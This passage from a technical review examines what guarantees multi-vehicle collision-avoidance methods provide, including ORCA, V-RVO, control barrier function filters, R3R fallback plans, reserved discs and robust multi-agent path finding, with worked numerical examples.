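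One way to keep ORCA's constraints satisfiable is to measure u from zero velocity instead of the current velocities. Bekris and colleagues note that ORCA needs such a setting to guarantee avoidance without communication, although they call the velocity set to zero the "preferred velocity", which is ORCA's term for the velocity that points to the goal. With this setting, standing still satisfies every constraint if the discs do not overlap, so a solution always exists. But each vehicle may close at most half of the free gap per horizon. For the two discs 10 metres apart and a horizon of 10 seconds, this is 0.45 metres per second, or 4.5 metres in total, the same distance a buffered Voronoi cell would allow. The vehicles also have to slow down further as they approach each other, so the rule works much like one that limits positions.

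Crowds are still difficult for cone-based methods. *SC3BF* (2026) presents a safety filter, which changes a proposed command only as much as needed to satisfy the rule. The filter permits some velocities inside the cone, and permits more as distance and the robot's speed increase. In simulations at three obstacle counts, with up to 100 moving obstacles, the robot reached its goal in 92%, 67% and 27% of runs, compared with 84%, 48% and 17% for an earlier filter, DPCBF. These results suggest that a less cautious cone helps a vehicle get through a crowd, but they measure arrivals rather than collisions. The filter also doesn't assume that the moving obstacles will do half the work of avoiding a collision.

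### Deadlock at narrow passages

Even when a vehicle can satisfy every constraint, it may do so by stopping. If two groups of vehicles are trying to pass through the same doorway in opposite directions, each vehicle slows to avoid the one in front of it until none can move. At least one vehicle then has to back away, but a rule that always picks the velocity nearest the preferred one doesn't make any vehicle do this. Cap and colleagues often saw ORCA bring robots to a near or complete standstill. They counted a run as failed if the robots had not arrived after 10 minutes, though an undisturbed trip took about 25 seconds.

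Whether vehicles reach their goals depends heavily on the layout of obstacles. In the original simulations by van den Berg and colleagues, four groups of 25 vehicles met in narrow passages between square obstacles and all reached their goals. In the same paper, the researchers warn that vehicles could get stuck in a U-shaped obstacle and propose a roadmap to guide them round it.

Dergachev and Yakovlev (2021), in *Distributed Multi-agent Navigation Based on Reciprocal Collision Avoidance*, add a temporary joint plan to ORCA. When a vehicle's average speed over recent steps falls below a threshold, it requests its neighbours' average speeds. If any neighbour is also too slow, the vehicle declares a deadlock and forms a group with its neighbours and their neighbours. The group members exchange positions and goals, and each computes the same collision-free plan on a small grid. They return to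 ORCA once all of them have finished the plan. On maps with tight passages, this raised the success rate from 10–15% to 95–99% in certain cases. Unlike ORCA alone, this method requires vehicles to exchange messages, because they can follow a common plan only if they all start from the same data. Dergachev and Yakovlev assume that vehicles within range exchange this information perfectly.

### Adding Voronoi cells

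V-RVO uses velocity cones to choose a direction and buffered Voronoi cells to keep the vehicles apart. Each vehicle computes its cell and overlays its neighbours' cones on it. From the parts of the cell's edge that no cone covers, it picks the point that requires the smallest turn away from its goal. It then plans a motion that lets it brake to a stop at that point. The cones let the vehicle turn early, as under ORCA, but the proof of separation in *V-RVO* uses only the cells.

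This removes the assumption that vehicles can change velocity instantly. In the simulations, vehicles with a radius of 0.25 metres had a top speed of 2 metres per second and could brake at 1 metre per second squared, so they needed up to 2 metres to stop, eight times their radius. V-RVO's guarantee also depends much less on feasibility. If the cones conflict, the vehicle may lack a good direction, but it can still stop within its cell.

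V-RVO avoided collisions in two simulations where ORCA did not, one with 25 vehicles and one with 70. The 25 vehicles had limited acceleration, but *V-RVO* does not state whether the 70 did, so only the smaller simulation clearly tests the braking rule. Each simulation was a single scenario, so the results show that ORCA can fail in these conditions but not how often.

The proof for vehicles that must brake shows that a vehicle can stop inside its present cell, but the cell changes whenever a neighbour moves. If a neighbour advances 1 metre towards a vehicle that has barely moved, the midline between them shifts half a metre towards that vehicle, and the vehicle's planned stopping point may now lie outside its new cell. Frequent replanning keeps each shift small, but the proof does not show that the vehicle can always stop inside the next cell.

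*V-RVO* keeps two of ORCA's assumptions. The first is that positions and velocities are known exactly, and the paper leaves sensor errors to future work. An error in a neighbour's velocity would mainly make the choice of direction worse, but an error in the neighbour's position would move the midline on which the proof depends. The second assumption is that every vehicle uses V-RVO, which is necessary to guarantee that none of them collide. Among vehicles that follow a different rule, the method aims to ensure that its own vehicle is at rest if a collision happens, and that a slow-moving vehicle coming towards it has enough time to stop or replan. If the other vehicle does neither, the two can still collide.

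Deadlock also remains possible. To break a deadlock, a vehicle that has stopped short of its goal picks the neighbour closest to its goal direction, has the surrounding vehicles hold still, and swaps places with that neighbour. This worked when 16 vehicles moved from a circle into a four-by-four grid, a task in which some got stuck without the swap, but Arul and Manocha do not claim that it resolves every deadlock.

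## How can separation be guaranteed for vehicles that cannot stop at once?

A vehicle with momentum can be certain to crash well before it touches anything. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 kilometres per hour towards a large wall 2 metres away. Even braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 48 metres to stop. Its position is collision-free, but its state, meaning its position and velocity together, is unsafe.

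### States from which a collision is certain

A state belongs to the region of inevitable collision if every sequence of commands the vehicle could follow eventually leads to a collision. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) explores the same idea for fixed and moving obstacles. For a vehicle on a line that can brake at 1 metre per second squared, the stopping distance from speed v is v²/2, so doubling the speed makes the region in front of an obstacle four times as long. In two dimensions the vehicle may also be able to swerve, and the shape of the region becomes much harder to work out. LaValle describes a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a network of corridors. If every route through the cave leads to a crash, the region includes the whole cave and every state outside it from which the aeroplane can't avoid flying in.

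LaValle knows of no practical way to determine exactly which states lie in the region. Bekris and colleagues call the computation intractable because it has to cover every possible trajectory over infinite time. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* adds that most approximations either are too cautious or give no proper guarantee.

A planner doesn't need the exact region, however. It can show that a state lies outside the region by finding one escape, such as braking in a straight line or, for an aircraft, flying in a circle. A planner that keeps to states with a known escape will never accept one from which a collision is unavoidable, though it will sometimes reject safe states.

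A rule that checks only the next step does not account for the time a vehicle needs to stop. Bekris and colleagues start from a simple protocol in which each robot plans its next few seconds, discards any plan that conflicts with its neighbours' announced plans, and follows the best one left. The protocol lacks recursive feasibility, meaning that a robot with a safe plan now may have none the next time it plans. They simulated the protocol on car-like robots that all had to pass through the same crossroads. With 4, 8 or 16 robots, they completed no runs until they gave each robot a braking manoeuvre as a fallback.

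### A barrier that allows for braking

A control barrier function is a function h of the vehicles' positions and velocities that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The rule limits how fast h may fall:

ḣ ≥ −k·h

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and k is a positive constant that the designer chooses. h may fall quickly when it is large, but the permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero as h approaches zero.

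If h starts at zero or above, it never turns negative, because the product h·e^(kt) never decreases. The product changes at the rate e^(kt)(ḣ + kh), which the rule keeps at zero or above. Therefore h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−kt) ≥ 0.

The choice of h matters more than the choice of k. The obvious h, the distance between two vehicles minus the separation distance d, falls at their closing speed, which vehicles with momentum cannot change at once. Suppose two vehicles are 5 metres apart and closing at 3 metres per second, where d is 1 metre and k is 0.5 per second. Then h is 4 metres and may fall by at most 2 metres per second, but it is falling by 3, and no command can immediately reduce that to 2.

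Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, therefore built the braking distance into h. Let aᵢ and aⱼ be the greatest accelerations of vehicles i and j, and let c be their closing speed, the part of their relative velocity that lies along the line between them. If both brake as hard as they can, the closing speed falls at the rate aᵢ + aⱼ and reaches zero after they have closed a distance of c²/(2(aᵢ + aⱼ)). This must not exceed the spare distance, ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ − d. Solving for c gives the greatest safe closing speed, and h is the amount by which the actual closing speed falls short of it:

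hᵢⱼ = √(2(aᵢ + aⱼ)(‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ − d)) − c

Suppose the same two vehicles are 5 metres apart, must stay at least 1 metre apart, and can each brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. They have 4 metres to spare, so the greatest safe closing speed is √(2 × 2 × 4) = 4 metres per second. If they drive towards each other at 2 metres per second each, each needs 2 metres to stop, and they come to rest exactly 1 metre apart.

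At a closing speed of 3 metres per second, h is 1. The safe limit is falling by 1.5 metres per second every second because the vehicles are getting closer. With k at 1 per second, h may fall by at most 1 metre per second every second, so the vehicles must reduce their closing speed by at least 0.5 metres per second every second. With k at 2, their closing speed may still rise slightly. At a closing speed of 4, h is zero and the rule requires a reduction of 2 metres per second every second, which is the vehicles' maximum combined braking. A larger k lets the vehicles drive normally for longer, but they must then brake harder.

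Wang and colleagues use γh³ instead of k·h, where γ is another positive constant. By the same argument, h falls no faster than h(0)/√(1 + 2γh(0)²t). The cubic term lets h fall faster when it is large but limits it to a much slower fall near zero.

### The safety filter

For any given state, the condition on ḣ is linear in the vehicles' accelerations. This makes it easy to turn into a safety filter. The planner proposes an acceleration ûᵢ for each vehicle, and the filter finds the accelerations uᵢ that

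minimise Σ‖uᵢ − ûᵢ‖²,

subject to one linear constraint for each pair of vehicles and to each vehicle's own acceleration limits. A problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints is a quadratic programme, which standard solvers handle quickly. When the proposed commands already satisfy every constraint, the filter leaves them alone.

The proof does not depend on where the proposals come from. *LEARN* (2025) places a filter of this kind around a learned policy for small quadrotors. Wang and colleagues tested their filter with proposals that would have led to collisions, such as sending eight small wheeled robots straight across a confined floor to swap places. The robots all reached their new positions without colliding. The experiment used an overhead camera, so it shows that the filter works on real wheels and motors but reveals little about how it performs with poor sensing.

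Solving one central programme for the whole fleet becomes slow as the fleet grows. Wang and colleagues measured 11.8 milliseconds per step for 20 robots and 238.3 for 100. They therefore split each pair's constraint between the two vehicles in proportion to their braking limits. If one vehicle can brake at 1.5 metres per second squared and the other at 0.5, the first takes three quarters of any reduction in closing speed and the second takes a quarter. The two shares add up to the original constraint, so the theorem still holds if both vehicles satisfy their shares. Each vehicle then solves its own small programme, which took 8.05 milliseconds in the fleet of 100. However, vehicles start to avoid one another earlier and take longer to reach their goals.

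The split requires no exchange of plans, but each vehicle must know its neighbours' positions, velocities and braking limits. It can ignore vehicles beyond a certain distance, because their constraint holds whatever either of them does. For identical vehicles with top speed β and braking limit a, this distance is

d + (∛(4a/γ) + 2β)²/(4a)

The required sensing distance is 8.8 metres for vehicles with a top speed of 2 metres per second, a braking limit of 1 metre per second squared, d = 1 metre and γ = 1. Lowering γ to 0.1 makes the filter gentler but raises the distance to 14.8 metres, so a vehicle with short-range sensors can't use a very gentle filter.

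### When the programme has no solution

The theorem guarantees that h stays non-negative as long as the commands satisfy the constraints, but not that such commands always exist. Even a single constraint can be impossible to satisfy if the braking limit in the formula is too high. Suppose the two vehicles in the worked case can brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared, perhaps because the floor is wet. At 5 metres apart and a closing speed of 4 metres per second, h is zero and the state counts as safe, but the vehicles need 8 metres to stop and have only 4 before they reach the minimum separation. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) gives the exact condition for barriers of this type. A single constraint has a solution at every state with h ≥ 0 if and only if the acceleration the formula requires of a vehicle is no greater than what the vehicle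 can produce in its weakest direction.

Designers can meet this condition for one vehicle and one moving obstacle. A proof for *SC3BF*, the filter with the less cautious cone, shows that for any safety radius, speed bounds and limits on acceleration and steering, the cone can be set so that the programme has a solution everywhere in the safe set. Proving that the vehicle stays in that set requires a second theorem, because having a solution at each state does not guarantee it.

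Each of several constraints may be satisfiable on its own even when no single command satisfies them all. Suppose vehicle B is parked against the wall at the end of a narrow aisle, and vehicle A drives towards it at a steady 3.2 metres per second. Both can accelerate or brake at 1 metre per second squared, d is 1 metre and k is 2 per second. B may stay at rest until A is 5 metres away, when B's share of the constraint starts requiring it to back away, which the wall prevents. The pair still counts as safe at that moment, with h at 0.8, because h was calculated as if B could retreat. But A needs 5.12 metres to stop by itself and has only 4 before it comes within d of B. If k were 1 per second, A could have been travelling at no more than 2.67 metres per second when the constraint first failed at 5 metres, and it would still have had room to stop.

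Wang and colleagues close this gap with a stricter h that requires each vehicle to be able to brake to a stop. A vehicle that brakes in a straight line from speed v covers v²/(2a). The stricter h puts a circle around this braking path, centred on its midpoint, and keeps the circles of any two vehicles at least d apart. In the aisle, this would limit A to 2.83 metres per second at 5 metres. If the programme still has no solution, the vehicle brakes as hard as it can until it stops. The supporting lemma applies only when both vehicles begin to brake at the same moment, so it does not cover a partner that does not brake. In a simulation with two robots, the filter intervened for 5.4 seconds with the stricter h and 4.5 seconds with the original.

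Braking is less reassuring without such an h. *Density-Driven Area Coverage for Nonholonomic Multi-Robot Systems with Safety Guarantee* (2026) also stops a robot when its programme has no solution, but acknowledges that stopping does not by itself satisfy the barrier condition. Its barrier applies to a point ahead of each robot, so solving the programme does not by itself keep the robots' bodies apart.

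The difficulty is greater for more complex vehicles. *Feasibility and Singularity in High-Order Safety-Critical Control for Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) uses barriers in four nested stages, because the commands in its model act on a drone's position only through several intermediate quantities. It proves that the commands can always affect each pair's constraint, but notes that several such constraints may still have no common solution.

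A filter can try to steer away from states where no command satisfies every constraint. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, compute a margin that is positive when all the constraints have a common solution and negative when they do not. Their controller predicts this margin one step ahead for nine candidate commands and favours those that keep it above a target. In their test case, an ordinary filter's command led to a state where two constraints could each be satisfied but not both at once, while the new controller kept the margin positive. Like any controller with a short horizon, theirs may detect the problem only when every candidate already has a poor margin.

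### What slack does to the theorem

The usual engineering answer to an unsolvable programme is slack. The solver may violate a constraint by an amount δ, at a penalty, so that it always returns a command. The rule becomes

ḣ ≥ −k·h − δ

With a constant δ, the rule now lets h fall below zero but keeps it above −δ/k. If δ is 0.5 and k is 1 per second, h can fall towards −0.5. In the worked case, vehicles 5 metres apart with an h of −0.5 are closing at 4.5 metres per second. Even if both brake as hard as they can, they need 5.06 metres to stop, so their centres would meet.

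A designer who caps the slack δ can add a margin to cover the worst case and still prove a weaker theorem. Without a cap, there is no worst case from which to size the margin. The form of the penalty also matters, because penalising δ² makes the solver use a little slack whenever a constraint restricts the proposed command, even if it could satisfy the constraint exactly. If the proposal exceeds the limit by 1 metre per second squared and the penalty weight is 100, the optimal slack is about 0.01.

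Wang and colleagues relax their constraints in a different way that keeps the theorem. They multiply the permitted rate of fall by a factor r of at least 1, which the solver can choose at each step, so the rule becomes ḣ ≥ −r·γh³. At h = 0 the right-hand side is zero for any r, so h still cannot turn negative. In the two-robot simulation this cut the intervention time to 2.9 seconds. It also helps with some deadlocks, because a stuck robot can relax the constraint on its left and tighten the one on its right, so that the robots circle each other. But a larger r cannot guarantee a solution, because it has no effect at h = 0.

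The two kinds of relaxation can look alike in a settings file because each is a number that makes the filter less strict, but one changes how quickly vehicles may approach the limit and the other lets them cross it. Wang and colleagues also point out that the original condition drives h back up if it ever becomes negative. This helps little when vehicles are approaching head-on at the limit of their braking, because a negative h means they need to brake harder than they can.

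Experiments with slack are consistent with this. In *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) add a constraint that makes conflicts among a drone's other constraints less likely, and use slack for the rest. They report far fewer unsolvable programmes in dense traffic, but do not claim to eliminate them. The conventional predictive controller that Vielmetti and colleagues compared with R3R also uses slack. With a communication radius of only 1 unit, its safety rate was 87.5% with 4 vehicles and 37.5% with 16. Vielmetti and colleagues attribute these failures to the short radius, which let vehicles reach states with no safe way out before they were in communication range.

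### Plans that end in a fallback

R3R avoids the problem of missing solutions by ensuring that a vehicle always has a plan it can follow forever. It builds on gatekeeper, an earlier method for single vehicles by Agrawal, Chen and Panagou. Each time a vehicle replans, it uses three kinds of trajectory.

The nominal trajectory heads for the goal over a limited horizon and comes with no guarantee. The backup trajectory takes the vehicle into a backup set, a collection of states where a known controller can keep it forever. For a car this could mean standing still in a clear spot, and for a fixed-wing aircraft, flying in a circle. The candidate trajectory follows the nominal trajectory until a switch time and the backup trajectory after that.

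The vehicle first tries the latest possible time for switching from its nominal trajectory to its backup, so that it follows the nominal trajectory for as long as it can. If that candidate fails the checks, it tries earlier and earlier switch times, down to switching at once. The first candidate that passes becomes the committed trajectory, which the vehicle sends to its neighbours. If none passes, the vehicle continues on its old committed trajectory. In normal traffic, a vehicle replans before it reaches the switch, so it may never have to use its backup.

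A candidate is valid if it meets five conditions:

1. It stays clear of fixed obstacles until it reaches its backup set.
2. It reaches the backup set by a stated time.
3. Its backup set is at least the separation distance from every neighbour's backup set.
4. The trajectory and the backup set lie within a fixed planning radius of the place where the vehicle made the plan.
5. It keeps the separation distance from every neighbour's committed trajectory until both vehicles have reached their backup sets.

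The third and fifth conditions turn a finite check into a guarantee for all time. The fifth covers the period when at least one of the two vehicles is still on its way to its backup set. After that, each vehicle stays in its own set, and the third condition keeps those sets apart.

### Why the radio must reach three planning radii

A vehicle can check its candidate only against vehicles it can hear. Vielmetti and colleagues make this sufficient by tying the planning radius R to the communication radius:

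communication radius = 3R + d

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose vehicle 1 committed to a valid trajectory at point P, vehicle 2 later committed to a valid trajectory at point Q, and the two vehicles then came within d of each other. Neither vehicle can be more than R from the point where it planned, so P and Q are less than 2R + d apart. When vehicle 2 planned at Q, vehicle 1 had left P but was still within R of it, so the vehicles were less than 3R + d apart and vehicle 2 could receive vehicle 1's transmissions. Vehicle 2 must therefore have checked its candidate against vehicle 1's committed trajectory. Under the third and fifth conditions, the two vehicles can then never come within d of each other, which contradicts the assumption.

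With a radio range of 50 metres and a separation distance of 2 metres, the planning radius is (50 − 2)/3 = 16 metres. The worst case shows why the division by three is necessary. Vehicle 1 plans at 0 metres on a line and drives back to −16. Vehicle 2 then plans at 34 metres, exactly 50 metres from vehicle 1. Vehicle 1 may come forward to 16 and vehicle 2 may advance to 18, so they stay at least 2 metres apart. If the planning radius were 18 metres, vehicle 1 could go back to −18 while vehicle 2 planned at 33, just out of range. Vehicle 1 could then return to 18 and vehicle 2 could advance to 15, and neither would have checked the other's plan.

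The argument covers fixed trajectories. Vielmetti and colleagues use induction over events to extend it to vehicles that keep replanning. The fleet starts empty, and a vehicle may join only if it already has a valid trajectory. When a vehicle replans successfully, its new trajectory is valid against those its neighbours hold at that moment. If replanning fails, the vehicle keeps its old trajectory, which is still valid because no other vehicle was allowed to invalidate it. Every vehicle therefore has a valid trajectory after each event, and the fleet remains safe until the next.

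The planning radius also limits speed. A vehicle that brakes at 5 metres per second squared must be able to stop within its 16 metres, so it can't exceed 12.6 metres per second. An aircraft that begins to circle at once still gets two turning radii away from its starting point, so its turning radius can be at most 8 metres. At either limit, the fallback would take up the whole planning radius and leave no room for progress.

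Bekris and colleagues derive a similar limit on top speed for their earlier protocol, in which robots also exchange trajectories with a fallback attached. The distance a robot covers in two planning cycles at top speed, plus its stopping distance, can be at most half of what is left after subtracting the robot's size from the radio range. With a 50-metre range, 2-metre robots and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the limit is 8.4 metres per second if a planning cycle lasts 1 second, and 13.6 if it lasts 0.2.

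### What the R3R simulations test

Vielmetti and colleagues simulated vehicles that, like aircraft, move at a fixed speed and can only steer. Each vehicle's backup was to circle. They placed 8 to 128 vehicles in a city-like map, and up to 16 in an empty space and on an office floor plan. They ran each scenario five times. No run violated the separation distance, and every vehicle reached its goal, apart from the deadlock in the 128-vehicle scenario.

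The theorem already covers safety here, so the runs add evidence that vehicles following such a restrictive rule can still get through dense traffic. The settings helped, because the planning radius was 5.16 units and the turning radius 0.25, so a backup circle took up only about a tenth of the planning radius. Vehicles that turn less sharply would have far less room to travel before they had to begin their fallback. In separate trials, replanning attempts failed more often as traffic became denser.

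R3R requires messages to be instant and able to carry any amount of data. It also forbids neighbours from replanning at the same moment, because each could check its new plan against the other's old one, and both could approve a move into the same gap. Vielmetti and colleagues consider the ban on simultaneous replanning mild when messages are instant, and leave realistic networks to future work. Bekris and colleagues make weaker assumptions about communication. In their protocol, a robot follows a new plan only if every neighbour acknowledges it in time. Otherwise it takes its fallback, which the neighbours already know about, so a lost message slows the robot's progress.

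### A reserved disc for vehicles that cannot stop

An aircraft can also keep a fallback without announcing any trajectory. In *Decentralized cooperative policy for conflict resolution in multi-vehicle systems*, a 2006 manuscript, Pallottino, Scordio and colleagues consider vehicles that all move at the same constant speed and have the same minimum turning radius r. A vehicle that turns right as sharply as it can flies in a fixed circle. Its reserved disc is centred on that circle's centre and has radius r + d/2.

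The disc stops at once when the vehicle begins its tight right turn, and it can move off in any direction once the vehicle has turned to face that way. This lets a vehicle that cannot stop follow a rule designed for vehicles that can.

Discs may touch but must never overlap. When two discs touch, neither may move towards the other, and each vehicle can always hold its disc still by circling. Each vehicle is always d/2 inside the edge of its disc, so two vehicles in separate discs are at least d apart. Pallottino and colleagues prove that if the discs start apart, the vehicles will always stay at least d apart, however many there are.

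A vehicle steers its disc straight towards its goal when the way is clear. If another disc is in the way, the vehicle rolls its own disc round the other's edge, always in the same direction. This requires only the positions and headings of vehicles within 4r + d, and at most six other discs can touch a vehicle's own. The vehicles do not share their goals or intentions, but they must all circle to the right. If one circled to the left, its disc would be on its other side, and its neighbours would calculate the disc's position incorrectly.

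The proof of liveness, meaning that every vehicle reaches its goal, is much weaker. Pallottino and colleagues prove it only for two vehicles whose goals are far enough apart. For larger groups, they show that goals packed too closely can trap vehicles in an endless roundabout, and they conjecture that sufficiently spread-out goals always prevent this. They tested the conjecture in 27,000 random simulations with ten vehicles, and all succeeded. This gives 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% for that number of vehicles and that separation distance. The result is statistical and applies to random starting positions and goals, so a rare arrangement could still cause a livelock.

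### What each method demands

The methods differ most in how much space and information they need. The table compares them for identical vehicles that must stay 2 metres apart. Each travels at 10 metres per second and can accelerate at 5 metres per second squared in any direction, which gives a smallest turning radius of 20 metres at that speed. The R3R figures include only what the fallback needs and leave no room for the vehicles to make progress.

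| Method | What a vehicle must know about others | Range needed | If no new motion passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter, γ = 1 | Position, velocity and braking limit | 28 m | No guarantee with the basic h; brake with the stricter one |
| R3R with braking | Committed trajectory and backup set | 32 m | Continue on the old trajectory and stop |
| R3R with circling | Committed trajectory and backup set | 122 m | Continue on the old trajectory and circle |
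| Reserved discs | Position and heading | 82 m | Circle inside the disc |

Much of the difference in spacing comes from whether a vehicle can stop. Two vehicles with a barrier filter can approach head-on to within 22 metres before both must brake fully. The centres of two reserved discs must always be at least 42 metres apart, although the vehicles need only 2 metres between them. That spacing may be acceptable for aircraft in open sky but not in a warehouse.

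The barrier filter suits vehicles that can sense one another well but can't exchange plans. Because it recalculates from the measured state at every step, it can also correct for a gust of wind or a slipping wheel, provided the braking limits leave some reserve. R3R doesn't have to solve a new problem in an emergency, but its proof assumes that each vehicle follows its committed trajectory exactly. A vehicle that drifts half a metre off its path can be half a metre closer to its neighbours than planned, so a designer has to add both vehicles' largest expected tracking errors to d.

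## What does a centrally computed plan guarantee once vehicles run late?

A vehicle that follows its path exactly can still be in the wrong place if it is late. Lateness matters most where a central planner keeps vehicles apart by scheduling them to use the same stretch of floor at different times.

### Paths on a graph

Multi-agent path finding (MAPF) represents the floor as a graph. Each vertex is a place where a vehicle can stand, such as a grid cell, and an edge connects two vertices if a vehicle can drive directly between them. In each time step, a vehicle either waits or moves along one edge. The planner must find a path from start to goal for every vehicle without vertex conflicts (two vehicles at the same vertex at the same step) or swap conflicts (two vehicles trading places in one step).

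Planners usually minimise the sum of all travel times or the arrival time of the last vehicle. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A common method is conflict-based search, published by Sharon and colleagues in 2015. A low-level search plans a path for one vehicle at a time, and a high-level search resolves collisions between the paths. *Multi-Agent Path Finding with Delay Probabilities* (Ma, Kumar and Koenig, 2016) describes this two-level structure.

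Suppose two one-way aisles cross at cell C. Vehicle A drives east from cell W through C to E, and vehicle B drives north from S through C to N.

1. The low-level search plans each vehicle's shortest path as if it were alone. Each path takes two steps, so the total is 4.
2. The high-level search compares the paths and finds both vehicles in C at step 1.
3. It creates two alternatives, one that bans A from C at step 1 and one that bans B.
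4. The low-level search replans the banned vehicle in each alternative. That vehicle waits for one step before it sets off, which raises the total to 5.
5. The high-level search picks an alternative with the lowest total, finds no conflict in it and stops.

The resulting plan has the lowest possible total. A and B cannot both be in C at step 1, so every conflict-free plan obeys at least one of the two bans, and splitting the search rules none of these plans out. Adding a ban never shortens a path, and the search always examines the alternative with the lowest total first. So when it reaches one without conflicts, none of the others can lead to a plan with a lower total.

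The plan guarantees that no two vehicles will share a vertex or swap places, as long as every vehicle keeps to the timetable. In *Persistent and Robust Execution of MAPF Schedules in Warehouses*, Hönig, Kiesel and colleagues (2019) point out that real robots cannot keep to it, because the time an action takes varies with load, control errors and unforeseen slow-downs.

Suppose the search returned the plan in which A waits, so B is due in C at step 1 and A at step 2. If B sets off one step late, both arrive in C at step 2 and collide, even though each followed the path it was given.

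When a vehicle runs late, emergency braking can prevent a collision but still leave the plan impossible to complete. Cap and colleagues describe two robots that must pass through a narrow corridor in opposite directions. The second is supposed to wait until the first has come out. If the first enters five time units late and the second sets off on schedule, they meet in the middle. They either crash or, if a low-level safety mechanism stops them in time, block each other permanently.

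### Plans with room for k late steps

One remedy is to leave gaps in the timetable. A k-robust plan stays free of collisions even if any number of vehicles run up to k steps late. For k = 1, no vehicle may enter a cell that another occupied one step earlier. In the example, A then has to enter C at step 3 instead of step 2, which raises the total travel time to 6.

These gaps take up a lot of room. As an example, *Robust Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery with Delays* (2023) describes a vehicle that visits three cells in three steps. An ordinary plan reserves three combinations of cell and step for it. With k = 1, the planner reserves eight, because this vehicle may be late and so may any vehicle that uses the cells before it. For large k, the planner may find no path.

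If a person might block a robot for seven steps, k must be at least 7. A second vehicle may then enter a shared cell no sooner than eight steps after the first, even when no vehicle is late. *Introducing Delays in Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2023) argues that robust plans take a lot of computation and are overly conservative. Its method starts from an ordinary plan and repairs it by delaying other vehicles when one runs late.

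Papers also define k differently. *When Agents Break Down in Multiagent Path Finding* (2025) describes plans that tolerate up to k delays in total, at any times and to any vehicles, whereas the pickup-and-delivery paper allows up to k consecutive delays for each vehicle. With ten vehicles and k = 2, the first definition covers up to two delays across the fleet and the second covers up to twenty.

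### Order of passage instead of clock time

The action dependency graph, which Hönig and colleagues introduced, keeps the order in which vehicles pass through each cell and drops the times. Each node is one action of one vehicle, such as A's move from W to C. An arrow from one action to another means the second may start only after the first has finished. Arrows run from each action of a vehicle to its next action, and from a vehicle's move out of a cell to a later vehicle's move into it.

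In the example, an arrow runs from B's move out of C to A's move into C. If B is a minute late, A waits a minute. No vehicle starts to enter a cell until the previous one has completely left, so the two cannot collide there, however long the delay.

The vehicles also avoid deadlock if the graph has no cycles. An unfinished action may have to wait for another, which may have to wait for a third, and so on. Because the graph is finite and has no cycles, this chain must end at an unfinished action that is waiting for nothing. At least one vehicle can therefore always proceed until the plan is finished, and the plan will finish if every action takes a finite time.

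Some valid MAPF plans have a cycle in their dependency graph. Suppose four vehicles fill a two-by-two block and each moves one cell clockwise in the same step. They never share a cell or swap places, so conflict-based search may return this plan. But each vehicle has to wait for the one ahead of it to leave, so the four dependencies form a cycle. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Zahrádka, Mužíková and colleagues, 2025) uses only 1-robust plans, which rule out such rotations.

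A fixed order at each crossing can still lead to deadlock if the graph for the whole fleet contains a cycle. In Lin and colleagues' OpenRing experiments, fleets deadlocked even though they were following a planned order of passage.

Hönig and colleagues assume that a robot stays close to its path, eventually finishes every action and promptly reports when it has done so. A lost report makes other robots wait, but a false one can cause a collision. The seven-robot demonstrator that Zahrádka and colleagues built depends heavily on these reports because its robots neither sense nor communicate with one another, and the server doesn't track their positions. Each robot estimates its own position from its wheel movements and a camera that reads markers on the floor. If it wrongly reports that it has left a cell, the server will send the next robot in, and the only remaining protection is a bumper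 that pauses the robot after contact.

*From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution* (2025) calls execution by dependency graph the most widely adopted approach in real deployments. *Which MAPF Model Works Best for Automated Warehousing?* says industry also widely uses a simpler scheme, in which each robot plans alone and reserves floor space in a shared table. The paper argues that both approaches give the same robustness guarantees.

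### RMTRACK: who has to wait

Cap and colleagues' method, RMTRACK, also preserves the planned order, but does so with a rule that each robot applies at every time step. The robots are discs of radius r, and a planner has given each robot i a trajectory πᵢ that is free of collisions if every robot is on time. Robot i's progress xᵢ is the number of trajectory steps it has completed. At each time step, xᵢ rises by one if the rule lets the robot go and nothing blocks it, and otherwise stays the same.

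For two robots, the pair (xᵢ, xⱼ) is a point in a plane called the coordination space. Some points correspond to collisions:

Cᵢⱼ = {(xᵢ, xⱼ) : ‖πᵢ(xᵢ) − πⱼ(xⱼ)‖ < 2r}

If both robots are on time, their progress is always equal and the point moves up the diagonal, which is clear of Cᵢⱼ because the original plan has no collisions. A delay moves the point off the diagonal. The rule then applies to whichever robot is ahead. If xᵢ > xⱼ, robot i may advance only if

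(xᵢ + 1, y) ∉ Cᵢⱼ for every y from xⱼ to xᵢ + 1.

Robot i compares its next position with every position that robot j will pass through until j has caught up. With more than two robots, i has to pass this test against every robot behind it.

Suppose robots A and B, each with a radius of 0.75 metres, move 1 metre per step along paths that cross at right angles. B is due at the crossing at step 3 and A at step 7. They overlap if A has travelled 6, 7 or 8 metres while B has travelled 2, 3 or 4. A passer-by stops B after 1 metre. A continues to 5 metres, which is 2 metres before the crossing, and waits there because its next step would take it to 6 while B still has to pass through 2, 3 and 4. Once B reaches 5 metres, A may go. If A is late instead, B never has to wait, because A cannot reach the crossing before B is through it.

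The proof of safety requires a margin of one step around the diagonal:

(t + 1, t) ∉ Cᵢⱼ and (t, t + 1) ∉ Cᵢⱼ for every step t before the last.

Without this margin, the rule can fail when two robots have made equal progress, because it lets both go without a check. Suppose A had been due at the crossing at step 6. If both robots are on time, they never come closer than about 2.1 metres. But if something blocks B at progress 4 while A advances from 4 to 5, A is 1 metre before the crossing and B is 1 metre past it. Their centres are then 1.41 metres apart, less than the 1.5 metres that two discs of this size need. Cap and colleagues consider the margin negligible when steps are short, and suggest planning with slightly larger discs to provide it.

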